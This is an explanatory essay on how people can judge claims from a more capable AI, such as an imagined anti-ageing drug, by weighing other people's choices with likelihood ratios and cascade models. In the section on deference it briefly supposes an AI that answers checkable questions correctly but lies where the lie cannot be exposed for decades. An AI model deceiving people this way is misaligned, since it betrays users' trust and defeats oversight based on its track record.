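# Using other people's choices to judge claims made by a more capable AI

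## Why would anyone judge an AI's claim by what other people do?

People who cannot test a claim themselves often look at what others do about it. A traveller in a strange town picks the fuller of two restaurants, and a patient asks the surgeon whether she would have the operation herself. Economists call this social learning. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as updating beliefs by observing other people's actions, observing the results of those actions, or talking to those people. People have more reason to rely on social learning when an AI knows more than they do, because most of their direct ways of checking its claims stop working.

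AI safety researchers study part of this problem as scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the question as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even without being able to reproduce its reasoning. Sometimes it can. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how a weak verifier can judge claims about computations far beyond its own reach if its exchange with the stronger system follows a suitable protocol. But someone has to run that protocol, and a member of the public reading an AI's answer on a phone has only the answer and perhaps some text that looks like the reasoning behind it.

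A model's chain of thought is a poor check on its answer. This is the text that many models write before the final answer, and it resembles a person working through a problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against treating it as an explanation. Studies have found that it does not always reflect the process that led to the answer, and many products show users only a summary from a smaller model, or a status label such as "analysing". Even faithful reasoning may be too long to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that understanding a new mathematical proof well enough to trust it takes months or even years. Few people try to check AI answers at all. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1% of the people who see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, click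 through to check them against the source. That figure measures habit more than ability, because those people could have checked.

Other checks need skills that most people lack. Scientific American reported on First Proof, a 2026 exercise in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems. Contestants from outside the relevant specialities did not know what to make of the confident proofs their models gave them, and the organisers had to check every submission. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof line by line once it is written in a suitable language. When an AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that he missed having an explanation of why the result holds, but that "one can check out that it's correct". No one can check a prediction about a pill's effects on the human body over the next two decades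 in the same way.

The natural way to test a prediction is to wait and see whether it comes true. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that uses AI to estimate when a cycle will end. The owner compares the estimate with the clock, and after enough loads knows how far to trust it. This works because the results come quickly and there are many of them.

### A drug that nobody can test in time

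Suppose an AI says a new drug slows ageing, but nobody can confirm the benefit for twenty years. Some people start to take it. Anyone else who has heard the claim must decide now whether to take it too.

The drug is imaginary, but the long wait is realistic. In mice, the testing programme of the US National Institute on Aging has found fourteen drugs or combinations that lengthen life. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that the most effective single drug, rapamycin, raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. But mice live for only two or three years. According to *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, rigorous randomised trials have not yet tested whether acting on ageing itself can delay several diseases at once in people. One such trial, of the diabetes drug metformin,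 would need an estimated 3,000 participants and five years of follow-up. It would count illnesses and deaths, which would not be enough to show that anybody aged more slowly.

Austad and colleagues propose twelve candidate measures of the speed of ageing, based on what slow-ageing mice have in common. If some of them also work in humans and show a change within months, the twenty years could shrink a good deal. For now, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* lists the lack of a universally accepted biomarker of ageing among the field's main obstacles.

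So the reader looks at what other people do. She can check whether a few hundred people are taking the drug or several million. Psychologists use the term social proof for the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a sign of what is correct or normal, and a large enough number can have this effect on her even if none of those people knows anything about ageing. She can also look to experts, people with tested knowledge of the subject, and try to find out whether the scientists who study ageing take the drug themselves. Or she can watch elites, people with high status or power, such as ministers and the founders of large companies. A member of an elite may know no more biology than she does, but he may have paid for advice from someone who knows more, and it is hard to tell from outside whether he has.

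In all of these cases she is looking at revealed choices, meaning what people do about a claim when something is at stake, not what they say about it. A scientist who praises the drug on television risks some damage to their reputation twenty years from now, while one who takes it every morning risks money and health today.

Actions also have the drawback of coming without reasons. Taking the pill shows that someone decided to take it, but not how confident they were or why they decided. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who can see the evidence of everyone who chose earlier with people who can see only the earlier choices. The first group's shared evidence keeps growing and they eventually settle on the right answer, while the second group's stops growing and they often settle on the wrong one. An expert's stated reasons can therefore be more useful than the expert's behaviour,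 at least to someone able to follow those reasons.

### How much is one opinion worth?

Comparing a crowd with an AI requires a common scale for evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a model of how people on social media judge news stories that carry an AI's verdict on whether they are true. The same arithmetic also applies to a drug.

Each person in the model has a private signal, which is evidence that others cannot see. The reader's private signal is her own impression of the claim, which she might base on how earlier miracle drugs turned out. The AI's answer is a shared signal, which is evidence that many people have received from one source. Unless stated otherwise, we assume that a person's own impression is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time.

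The scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Even odds give 0, positive numbers favour the claim, and negative numbers count against it. Independent pieces of evidence add up. A signal that is right with probability p adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the total if it supports the claim and subtracts that amount if it does not.

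The reader starts at even odds that the drug works. If it works, she has a 70% chance of forming a favourable impression; if it doesn't, she has a 30% chance of forming one by mistake. A favourable impression is therefore 70/30, or 2.33, times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. For the AI, the ratio is 85/15, or 5.67, and the logarithm is 1.73. These logarithms are the weights of a private impression and an AI answer, so one answer from the AI is worth about two people's impressions.

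If the AI recommends the drug and the reader's own impression is unfavourable, her total is 1.73 minus 0.85, or 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% that the drug works. She should side with the AI, but with less confidence than the 85% she would have had with no impression of her own. A friend then tells her that he also had an unfavourable impression of the drug before he heard the AI's answer. If his impressions are as reliable as hers and he formed this one separately, the total drops almost to zero, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. A hundred friends who merely repeat the AI's answer would not change the total, because she has already counted that answer.

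The calculation assumes the AI is equally prone to both kinds of error. If an AI was right 85% of the time overall but made most of its mistakes by recommending useless drugs, its yes should count for less than 1.73 and its no for more.

A crowd can settle on one choice in different ways, which the terms "herding" and "information cascade" help distinguish. Herding means many people making the same choice because they see others make it, for any reason, such as wanting to fit in, fearing they will miss out, or thinking the others know something. (This is a broad definition; Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that economists use the word in several senses.) An information cascade is a narrower idea, in which each person rationally copies earlier choices regardless of their own private signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani,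 Hirshleifer and Welch, introduced it in 1992 as the point at which it is best to follow the person ahead "without regard to his own information". New choices after that point add no evidence. If the copied choice is mistaken, the cascade is called a wrong cascade.

*Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) notes that every cascade produces a herd, but a herd can also form without a cascade, when people all act alike while the belief behind their actions is still shifting. The reader, watching strangers buy a drug, sees only their choices and may not be able to tell which is happening. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by having participants in an experiment report their beliefs as well as make choices.

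### Why not simply defer to the AI?

She could ignore what other people do and follow the AI's recommendation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar approach in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), for an AI far more capable than any human. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises his rule as saying that humanity should defer to a superintelligence wherever possible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's.

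*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument that philosophers give for deferring to authorities in general. If an authority reliably outperforms you, your best way to reach a correct view is to adopt its verdict in place of your own reasons, and mixing the two risks making you less accurate. In the reader's example, following the AI every time makes her right in 85% of cases, and going with her own impression whenever they disagree would lower that to 70%.

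Bostrom's principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, but the reader has only what it tells her. Before she defers, she has to know that the system is right about drugs like this one 85% of the time and that it honestly reports what it has found. Lange adopts a definition of authority from the philosopher Jäger that includes both conditions, since an authority must be both able and prepared to help a person reach the truth. A good record on questions that people can check supports the AI's ability only if it does equally well on questions they cannot check. The record is little evidence of honesty, because a system that meant to mislead could answer every checkable question correctly and lie only on the one where the lie would take twenty years to expose.

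Lange doesn't recommend full deference, for reasons like these. He argues that people should defer to a superior AI by default, but hold back when the claim lies outside the field where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the AI has probably not considered. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, propose a "principle of epistemic heed", under which people reason for themselves as far as they can while heeding what a superintelligence tells them. This is sensible advice for a doctor who has a scan to examine. But in the drug example, the reader has only one impression of her own to reason from, worth 0.85, and she has to look at other people again to find out whether a reliable authority disagrees.

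Taking most things on trust isn't new, as a commenter points out in reply to *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, an essay on how people might lose track of what is true during very fast AI progress (its author now considers much of its language overly dramatic). The commenter has never repeated the experiments showing that the Earth goes round the Sun, and trusts the community that did the work and scrutinised the results. But that trust rests on the fact that some people in the community did check. With the ageing drug, perhaps nobody has checked, however many people are taking it.

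What the reader can learn from another person's decision to take the drug depends on how much more probable that decision is if the drug works than if it does not. Four conditions bear on this:

1. The chooser has information. He knows something relevant to the drug beyond the AI's answer, which the reader has already.
2. The chooser has something at stake, and would pay for a mistake in money or health. A celebrity with a fee for being seen with the bottle may come out ahead even if the drug is useless.
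3. The chooser judges independently. He did not start because his colleagues had started, or because the same AI recommended it to him as well.
4. The chooser wants what the observer wants. A man of ninety may reasonably gamble on side effects that would be a bad bargain for a woman of thirty-five, and his choice can be right for him and still a poor guide for her.

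## When is another person's choice evidence?

To quantify the evidence from someone's decision to take the ageing drug, the reader needs the probability that the person would take it if it works and the probability that they would take it if it doesn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of the choice. The reader multiplies her odds that the drug works by this ratio, or adds the ratio's logarithm to her log-odds.

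Suppose informed people, such as scientists who study ageing, take the drug 60% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Some don't take a drug that works, because of its price or an illness of their own, and some are wrongly convinced by one that doesn't. The ratio is 60/20, or 3, so if the reader starts at even odds, seeing one of these people take the drug moves her to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which makes the choice slightly stronger evidence than her own impression (0.85) and much weaker than the AI's answer (1.73).

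Other people take the drug mainly for status. They might take it 80% of the time if it works and 70% of the time if it doesn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which raises the reader's confidence that it works from 50% to 53%. She would need about eight of these choices, all made independently, to match one from an informed person.

| What the reader sees | Probability if the drug works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds added | Belief, starting from 50% |
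|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed person takes it | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | +1.10 | 75% |
| Informed person declines | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Status-seeker takes it | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | +0.13 | 53% |
| Status-seeker declines | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.41 | 40% |

Refusals are also evidence. When a status-seeker declines the drug, the reader's log-odds move three times as far as when one takes it, because status-seekers usually take it anyway. But refusals are hard to observe, because people who consider a fashionable drug and decide against it mostly don't mention it, unlike most people who take it.

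The percentages in the table are made up, and the reader would have to estimate the real ones herself. In court, forensic experts present likelihood ratios, but few texts explain what the recipient should do with one, as Lund and Iyer (2022) note in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*. The reader doesn't even have an expert to supply the ratio. A survey might tell her that 60% of ageing scientists take the drug, but she also needs the share who would take it if it were useless, and no survey of this drug can measure both. Her best guide is probably how many scientists took earlier longevity drugs that turned out not to work.

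### A choice shows only that a belief passed a threshold

It is tempting to read a scientist's daily pill as a sign that she thinks the drug works. She may think nothing of the kind. Let B be what she gains if the drug works and H what she loses if it doesn't, counting side effects and money. If she believes the drug works with probability p, taking it is worth pB − (1 − p)H to her. This is positive when

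p > H / (B + H).

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1/10. Several extra years of healthy life could easily be worth nine times the downside of taking a mild drug, so a sensible scientist might take it while believing it will probably fail. The reader learns only that the scientist thinks the drug has more than a 10% chance of working, which could mean 11% or 99%.

A low threshold for acting can make a person's choice useless as evidence. Suppose a man starts at even odds that a drug works and then forms one private impression, which is right 70% of the time. He now thinks the probability that it works is either 70% or 30%. If his threshold is 50%, he takes the drug only after a favourable impression, so his choice reveals that impression and has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.33. If his threshold is 10%, he takes the drug whatever his impression was. The ratio is then 1, so even the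 choices of a thousand people like him would give the reader no evidence.

Taking a drug is the strongest evidence that it works when the person has a lot to lose and little to gain. Someone who takes it when the possible harm is three times the possible benefit must think it has more than a 75% chance of working. Refusals are most informative when they come from people with a lot to gain and little to lose. If a man would gain nine times what he risks and still refuses the drug, he must think its chance of working is below 10%.

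Higher stakes do not necessarily make a choice more revealing, because doubling both B and H leaves the threshold unchanged. They do give people a reason to investigate before they choose, which can improve the evidence behind the choice. A side payment can make the choice weaker evidence by lowering the threshold. Someone who receives a benefit F for taking the drug, whether or not it works, has a threshold of (H − F) / (B + H), which falls to zero once F is as large as H. F could be a celebrity's fee or the pleasure of belonging to a fashionable group.

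### Does a second person add anything?

Seeing two scientists take the drug would raise the reader's odds ninefold if their choices were independent, but only threefold if the second copied the first. Goldman (2001) gave the standard argument for this in *Experts*, where he asked how a layperson should decide between experts who disagree and whether it helps to count how many other experts are on each side.

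Goldman begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Ten thousand such followers don't make the guru's views more credible than ten would. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four people accepted it uncritically from one source. Goldman shows that even a reliable additional believer may add no evidence, because a follower who always agrees with the guru is exactly as reliable as the guru.

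His proof uses likelihood ratios. Call the two believers X and Y. The ratio for their both believing a claim is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The reader needs someone who is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

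A second person's choice can add evidence even if it is only partly independent of the first. Suppose X is right 70% of the time, so X's choice raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 70%. If Y agrees with X in 80% of the cases where X is right and 60% of those where X is wrong, the ratio of the two rates is 1.33, and Y's agreement raises her confidence to 76%. If Y were fully independent and also right 70% of the time, agreement would raise it to 84%.

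Goldman describes two ways Y can earn this extra weight. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. The second way matters for the drug because few scientists would have their own trial data, but many could find flaws in a colleague's case for taking it.

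Even modest dependence greatly reduces how much evidence a large group provides. According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), experts who replicate one another are no more accurate than one expert, however many there are, while many independent experts together come close to perfect information. Between these extremes, N experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, by the usual formula for equally correlated estimates. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts and a million experts are both worth about 3.3 independent ones.

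The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows nothing about whether experts are independent may assume they are until she has evidence otherwise, and so may go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often follow the same third person or group, and laypeople can know this. He allows that near-unanimity among critical scientists may carry weight. When experts divide more evenly, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. His example is that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

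Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth. He argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. A follower can be informative in at least one way, by choosing whom to follow. Suppose an adviser recommends the drug, and the reader thinks he is equally likely to be a good adviser, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. His recommendation raises her belief from 50% to 70%. She then learns that he has a student who follows him in everything. The student knows nothing about the drug but is a fair judge of advisers, and would follow a good one with 80% probability and a poor one with 20% probability. The reader's belief should now rise to 82%.

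Goldman's algebra still holds in this example, because the student is more likely to be following an adviser who is right. But someone who copies everything need not be a non-discriminating reflector, as the algebra's application had assumed. The student's judgement of her adviser still counts only once. A second student who joined because the first had joined would give the reader no new evidence, and long chains of such copying can turn into information cascades.

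People who reach their views separately may still have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. When a group reaches unfavourable conclusions so rarely, another favourable conclusion from that group is weak evidence.

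### What informed people choose for themselves

The figure of 60% against 20% is based on the assumption that knowledgeable people choose differently from everyone else because of what they know. Economists have tested this assumption in shops and hospitals.

*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) studied purchases of headache pills. At the time, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 store-brand tablets, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. The study used records of more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 American households between 2004 and 2011, and a survey that asked many of these households about their occupations and what they knew about the products. The average household bought the store brand 74% of the time, while pharmacists bought it 91% of the time.

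Pharmacists might differ from other shoppers in income or in where they shop, so the researchers compared people in the same chain, market and quarter and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than others to buy the store brand. Some might get discounts or free samples at work, but the effect of occupation was also sizeable among people not currently employed. The survey asked people to name the active ingredients of five national brands. Pharmacists got 89% right and the average respondent 59%. The most convincing result is that occupation made little further difference among shoppers who got them all right and also believed store brands to be just as safe.

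The buyers' knowledge was also quite specific to their own field. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household, but health care workers were no more likely than average to choose store brands for these products. So a reader looking for guidance on an anti-ageing drug would learn more from the choices of people who study ageing than from those of clever people in general.

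Bronnenberg and colleagues had to assume that a brand's true benefits are the same for experts and everyone else, which is reasonable for aspirin but less so for an ageing drug. Their data also can't directly provide a likelihood ratio, because nobody observed what the same pharmacists would have bought if Bayer's tablets really had been better. However, even experts were willing to pay extra for national brands of most foods and drinks, which hints that the pharmacists might have paid more for better tablets.

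Childbirth is a harder test, because patients decide under pressure and with a doctor advising them. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's list of licensed doctors. Their main sample included about 580,000 first births in families where at least one parent had a degree, and 3,286 of the mothers were doctors. In hospitals not owned by a health insurer, the doctors were 2.14 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, a relative reduction of about 7%. Nearly all the difference came from caesareans that began after the mother had tried to give birth naturally, when guidelines are least clear and the patient has little time to learn more.

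Two further results suggest that knowledge was responsible. In Texas, where the researchers knew many of the doctors' specialties, mothers in the most relevant specialties had caesarean rates about 4 points below those of non-doctors, while those in less relevant ones were only about 1 point below. The other result comes from California. Most hospitals and obstetricians earn more from a caesarean, but hospitals there owned by one large insurer had an incentive to perform fewer. Mothers who weren't doctors had rates almost 5 points lower in those hospitals, whereas doctors' rates, after adjustment for risk, were about the same in both kinds of hospital.

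The study also recorded how the births turned out, which makes it better evidence than purchase records. Outside the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer serious tears and fewer infections, and their babies did no worse on any measure and better on some. So the informed patients seem to have received better care, and other mothers would have done well to copy them. But they could hardly have learned what to copy by watching friends, because the unadjusted caesarean rates were 27.4% for doctors and 29.1% for others, a difference that took thousands of births to detect. A single doctor's delivery is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio very close to 1.

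In other areas of medicine, the gap is small even with a lot of data. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) uses records from the US military's health system to compare the care that nearly 35,000 doctors received as patients with the care that other officers received. It looks at treatments on which medical guidelines are clear, such as chest X-rays before eye surgery, which are of low value, and statins for patients with cardiovascular disease, which are of high value. Doctors followed the guidelines only slightly more closely than other officers, and in some cases no more closely. For most low-value care, the difference was less than a fifth of the distance between what other officers received and what the guidelines recommend.

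That result is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn medicine by watching doctors. Patients of every kind may mostly accept what the treating doctor proposes, in which case the treatment a doctor receives is only partly her own choice. The pharmacists chose for themselves what to buy. An ageing drug would be closer to the aspirin case if people could buy it without a prescription, and closer to the military records if they needed one.

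### Learning from a friend or wanting what he has

Whether informed people choose well is a separate question from why others follow them. When a friend starts taking the drug, the reader may conclude that it probably works. She may also dislike the thought of ageing faster than her friend. Both would lead her to buy it, but she is treating her friend's choice as evidence only in the first case.

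*Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that separated the two. In 2012 a Brazilian brokerage offered a new investment to 150 pairs of clients who were friends or relatives. The minimum stake was 2,000 reais (over $1,000 at the time), about half the median investor's monthly income. A broker phoned one member of each pair first. If that person wanted to buy, a computer lottery with even odds decided whether the purchase went through. So only some of the people who chose the investment ended up owning it.

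The broker then rang the other member of the pair on the same day. Where the first investor had wanted to buy, chance decided what the second one heard:

- Of 26 people who heard nothing about their friend, 42% chose to buy.
- Of 24 who heard that their friend had wanted the investment but lost the lottery, 71% chose to buy.
- Of 28 who heard that their friend had wanted it and got it, 93% chose to buy.

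The rise from 42% to 71% measures the effect of learning from the friend's choice, since the friend didn't get the investment. The rise from 71% to 93% measures the added effect of the friend owning it. In a later survey, 60% of the buyers in the last group said wanting to earn the same return as their friend had been a significant factor.

People seemed to learn fairly sensibly from their friends' choices. Those who rated their own financial knowledge as low became 58 percentage points more likely to buy after hearing of a friend's choice, while those who rated it higher hardly reacted. Knowledgeable friends also seemed to have more influence, although the groups were too small to establish that difference. The experiment shows only that people *treat* a friend's choice as evidence. Bursztyn and colleagues did not test whether copying led to better investments.

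An onlooker can learn almost nothing from the last group's behaviour. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and on average 93% of people in this group buy it. Even if all of them bought when it was good, 86% would have to buy when it was bad, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100/86, or 1.16. This is about the same as for the status-seekers. In ordinary life the two motives occur together, because people who choose a drug usually get to take it. A reader who sees a circle of friends all taking it can't tell how many of them learned something and how many didn't want to be left behind.

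### Actions that back up words

In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people pay attention to such choices because learning from others exposes them to manipulation by speakers who profit from spreading beliefs they don't hold. A good defence is to look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would go strongly against the speaker's interests if he didn't believe his own words. For example, someone who says a strange mushroom is safe may be lying, but if he also eats one, he almost certainly believes it.

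Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested the idea in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). They studied a campaign for home solar panels in several Connecticut towns, where volunteers encouraged their neighbours to sign up. Volunteers who had panels installed through the programme themselves recruited more households than those who had not.

The volunteers decided for themselves whether to install panels, so those who did might already have been more committed or persuasive. The researchers therefore also ran survey experiments that randomly assigned people to read about an organiser who had installed panels or one who hadn't. The organiser with panels was again more persuasive. The effect came from what participants thought the *organiser* believed about solar power, as Henrich's theory predicts.

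A display of this kind shows that the person's belief has passed the threshold in the earlier arithmetic, and makes it much less likely that he is bluffing, but the belief can still be false. Henrich used the theory to explain the spread of religion, counting martyrdom and vows of celibacy as displays, and people have died sincerely for religions that contradict each other. The solar volunteers had better evidence for their belief, since a household can read its electricity bill. Someone taking an ageing drug has to wait twenty years to find out whether it works, and could sincerely believe in it that whole time even if it doesn't.

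### When the informed have no knowledge of their own

The pharmacists could name the ingredient in the expensive pills. The doctors who were giving birth had trained on obstetric wards, and those with the most relevant training differed most from other mothers. Copying these people makes sense because they know something relevant to the choice that the person copying them doesn't.

When an AI understands a subject better than any scientist does, there may be nobody who can judge its claims well enough to be worth copying. Suppose the AI recommends the ageing drug because of a pattern across thousands of biological measurements that no human researcher can follow. The scientists would still have to decide whether to take the drug, but their training would be much less help in telling whether it works. They might take it 45% of the time if it works and 35% if it doesn't. The ratio of those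 rates is 1.29, down from 3, so seeing a scientist take the drug would raise a reader's belief that it works from 50% to 56%, rather than to 75%.

She would have trouble noticing the change. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the scientists' average take-up is 40% whether they take it 60% of the time when it works and 20% when it doesn't, or 45% and 35%. They have the same qualifications in both cases, and may be just as sincere and have just as much to lose. To find out which kind she is watching, she would have to ask them why they take the drug, and whether they have any grounds beyond an answer from the same AI she consulted.

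Even if scientists can't follow the AI's argument about human ageing, they can still measure liver damage within months and judge whether the drug's effects in mice were real. This makes their decision to refuse the drug more useful as evidence than their decision to take it. If a toxicologist reads the safety data and stops taking the pill, the reader has a good reason to stop too, even though neither of them knows whether it slows ageing.

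## How does copying turn into a cascade?

A crowd can stop learning even when everyone in it reasons correctly. Economists usually explain this with a model that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992. Banerjee independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). We can apply the model to the ageing drug, leaving the AI out for now.

People decide one at a time whether to take the drug, in an order that everyone knows. Each person has a private impression of whether it works, formed separately and right 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not those people's impressions. Everyone starts out thinking the drug is as likely to work as not, and would gain as much from a drug that works as they would lose from one that doesn't, so they take it if they think it more likely than not to work. Someone whose evidence is exactly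 balanced follows their own impression.

Call the first four people Anna, Ben, Carla and David.

1. Anna has only her own impression, so she follows it. Suppose she takes the drug. Everyone can now infer that her impression was favourable.
2. If Ben's impression is also favourable, he takes the drug. If it is unfavourable, it cancels Anna's (0.85 − 0.85 = 0), so he follows his own impression and declines. His choice reveals his impression in both cases. Suppose he takes the drug.
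3. Carla now has two favourable impressions to go on besides her own. If hers is unfavourable, it cancels only one of them, and she still thinks the drug has a 70% chance of working. She takes it whatever her impression is.
4. David sees three people taking the drug, but he knows that Carla would have taken it anyway, so her choice adds no evidence. He is in the same position as she was and also takes it. So does everyone after him.

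If Anna and Ben had made different choices, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carla would have been in Anna's position. A cascade therefore starts as soon as one option is two choices ahead, and that option can just as easily be declining the drug.

Carla is right to copy, since in her situation an unfavourable impression would mislead her 70% of the time. But by copying she withholds her impression from David and everyone after him. Banerjee calls this harm to other people the "herd externality". In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person chooses A for its slight initial advantage, and all 100 end up eating there.

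### How often is the crowd wrong?

If each impression is right with probability q, the first two people are both right with probability q² and both wrong with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise they disagree, and the next two people start again from even odds. Only agreement ends the process, so the probability that the cascade is a wrong one is

(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

For q = 0.7 this is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. Two people are enough to start a cascade 58% of the time, and ten are enough almost 99% of the time.

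Extra people don't reduce the 15.5% chance that the cascade is wrong, because their choices don't reveal their own impressions. If fifteen people instead wrote down their impressions and voted, the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time, and the majority of a hundred would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. But a million people in a cascade add only 1.69 to the reader's log-odds, the same as two private impressions and slightly less than the 1.73 she would add for a single answer from the AI.

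Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in this simple model, the difference between the number of people who took the drug and the number who declined contains all the evidence, so the reader doesn't need to know the order in which people chose. She does need both numbers, though, and people who decline a drug are hard to count.

The 15.5% also depends on what people do when their evidence is exactly balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin. Ben might then take the drug despite an unfavourable impression, and Carla can't tell whether his impression was unfavourable. She still copies two people who agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence, and the crowd is wrong more often. If evenly balanced people always copied the person before them, everyone would follow Anna and the crowd would be wrong as often as she is.

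| Accuracy of each impression | Wrong cascades if balanced people follow their own impression | If they toss a coin | If they copy the person before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 36.8% | 40% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 30% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

Exact ties are rare outside models, but small differences in people's accuracy matter in much the same way. If Anna is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Ben should copy her even when his own impression disagrees, so the cascade starts after one choice and is wrong 29% of the time. If Anna is right only 69% of the time, Ben should use his own impression, and the cascade is wrong about 20% of the time. A slightly better-informed first person can therefore leave everyone from Carla onwards worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues derived this result and argued that well-informed people are likely to go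 first in practice, because they have the least to gain from waiting to see others' choices.

### Why a cascade is easy to break

Suppose a million people have taken the drug, and then a public report says it doesn't work. The report is right 70% of the time, so it is no more reliable than one person's impression, but it still cancels half of the evidence behind the cascade. The next person with an unfavourable impression then has equally strong evidence for and against the drug, so they follow their own impression and decline. People's choices have started to reveal their impressions again. With the coin-tossing rule, even a report that was right 57% of the time would be enough to break the cascade.

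Once a cascade has started, new members don't make it harder to break up. They do in other kinds of herding, where people conform because others would punish them for being different, or because a product is more useful when many people own it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this difference to explain why fads can end abruptly. One of their examples is oat bran, which suddenly became popular after early medical reports that it lowered cholesterol. A study that contradicted those reports ended the fad, although a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

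Another possible case is a village in New Mexico where 84 farmers were introduced to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers decided it tasted worse. They could learn that from one harvest, but early evidence against the ageing drug's benefits would have to come from something other than its users' experience.

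Even infrequent public reports can make a correct cascade more likely. In one set of calculations by Bikhchandani and colleagues, private impressions are right 75% of the time, and the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. Adding equally reliable public reports, at an average of one per thousand people, raises that figure to 86%. With ten reports per thousand people, it rises to 98%.

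Once a cascade has begun, new public information helps everyone who has yet to choose, because earlier choices had stopped adding evidence. But public information released before anyone has chosen can make some people worse off, because early choosers may rely on it, and their choices then reveal less of what they know themselves. An AI's answer is this second kind of information when everyone hears it before choosing.

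### What if some people have much stronger evidence?

A cascade can last because nobody's private evidence is strong enough to outweigh it. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when the strength of private evidence has no limit. Private signals are unbounded if, however confident the crowd becomes, the next person might have evidence strong enough to overrule it. A wrong crowd then can't last forever, because someone with very strong evidence eventually breaks away, and the people who come after can infer that the evidence must have been strong. If people all want the same thing, only a finite number will ever choose wrongly.

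Smith and Sørensen also allowed people to want different things, and found that learning can then get stuck in another way. Beliefs settle at a point where nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices, and people of each type keep splitting between the two options forever. This could happen with the ageing drug if the old and the young weigh its side effects differently and an onlooker can't tell which group made which choices.

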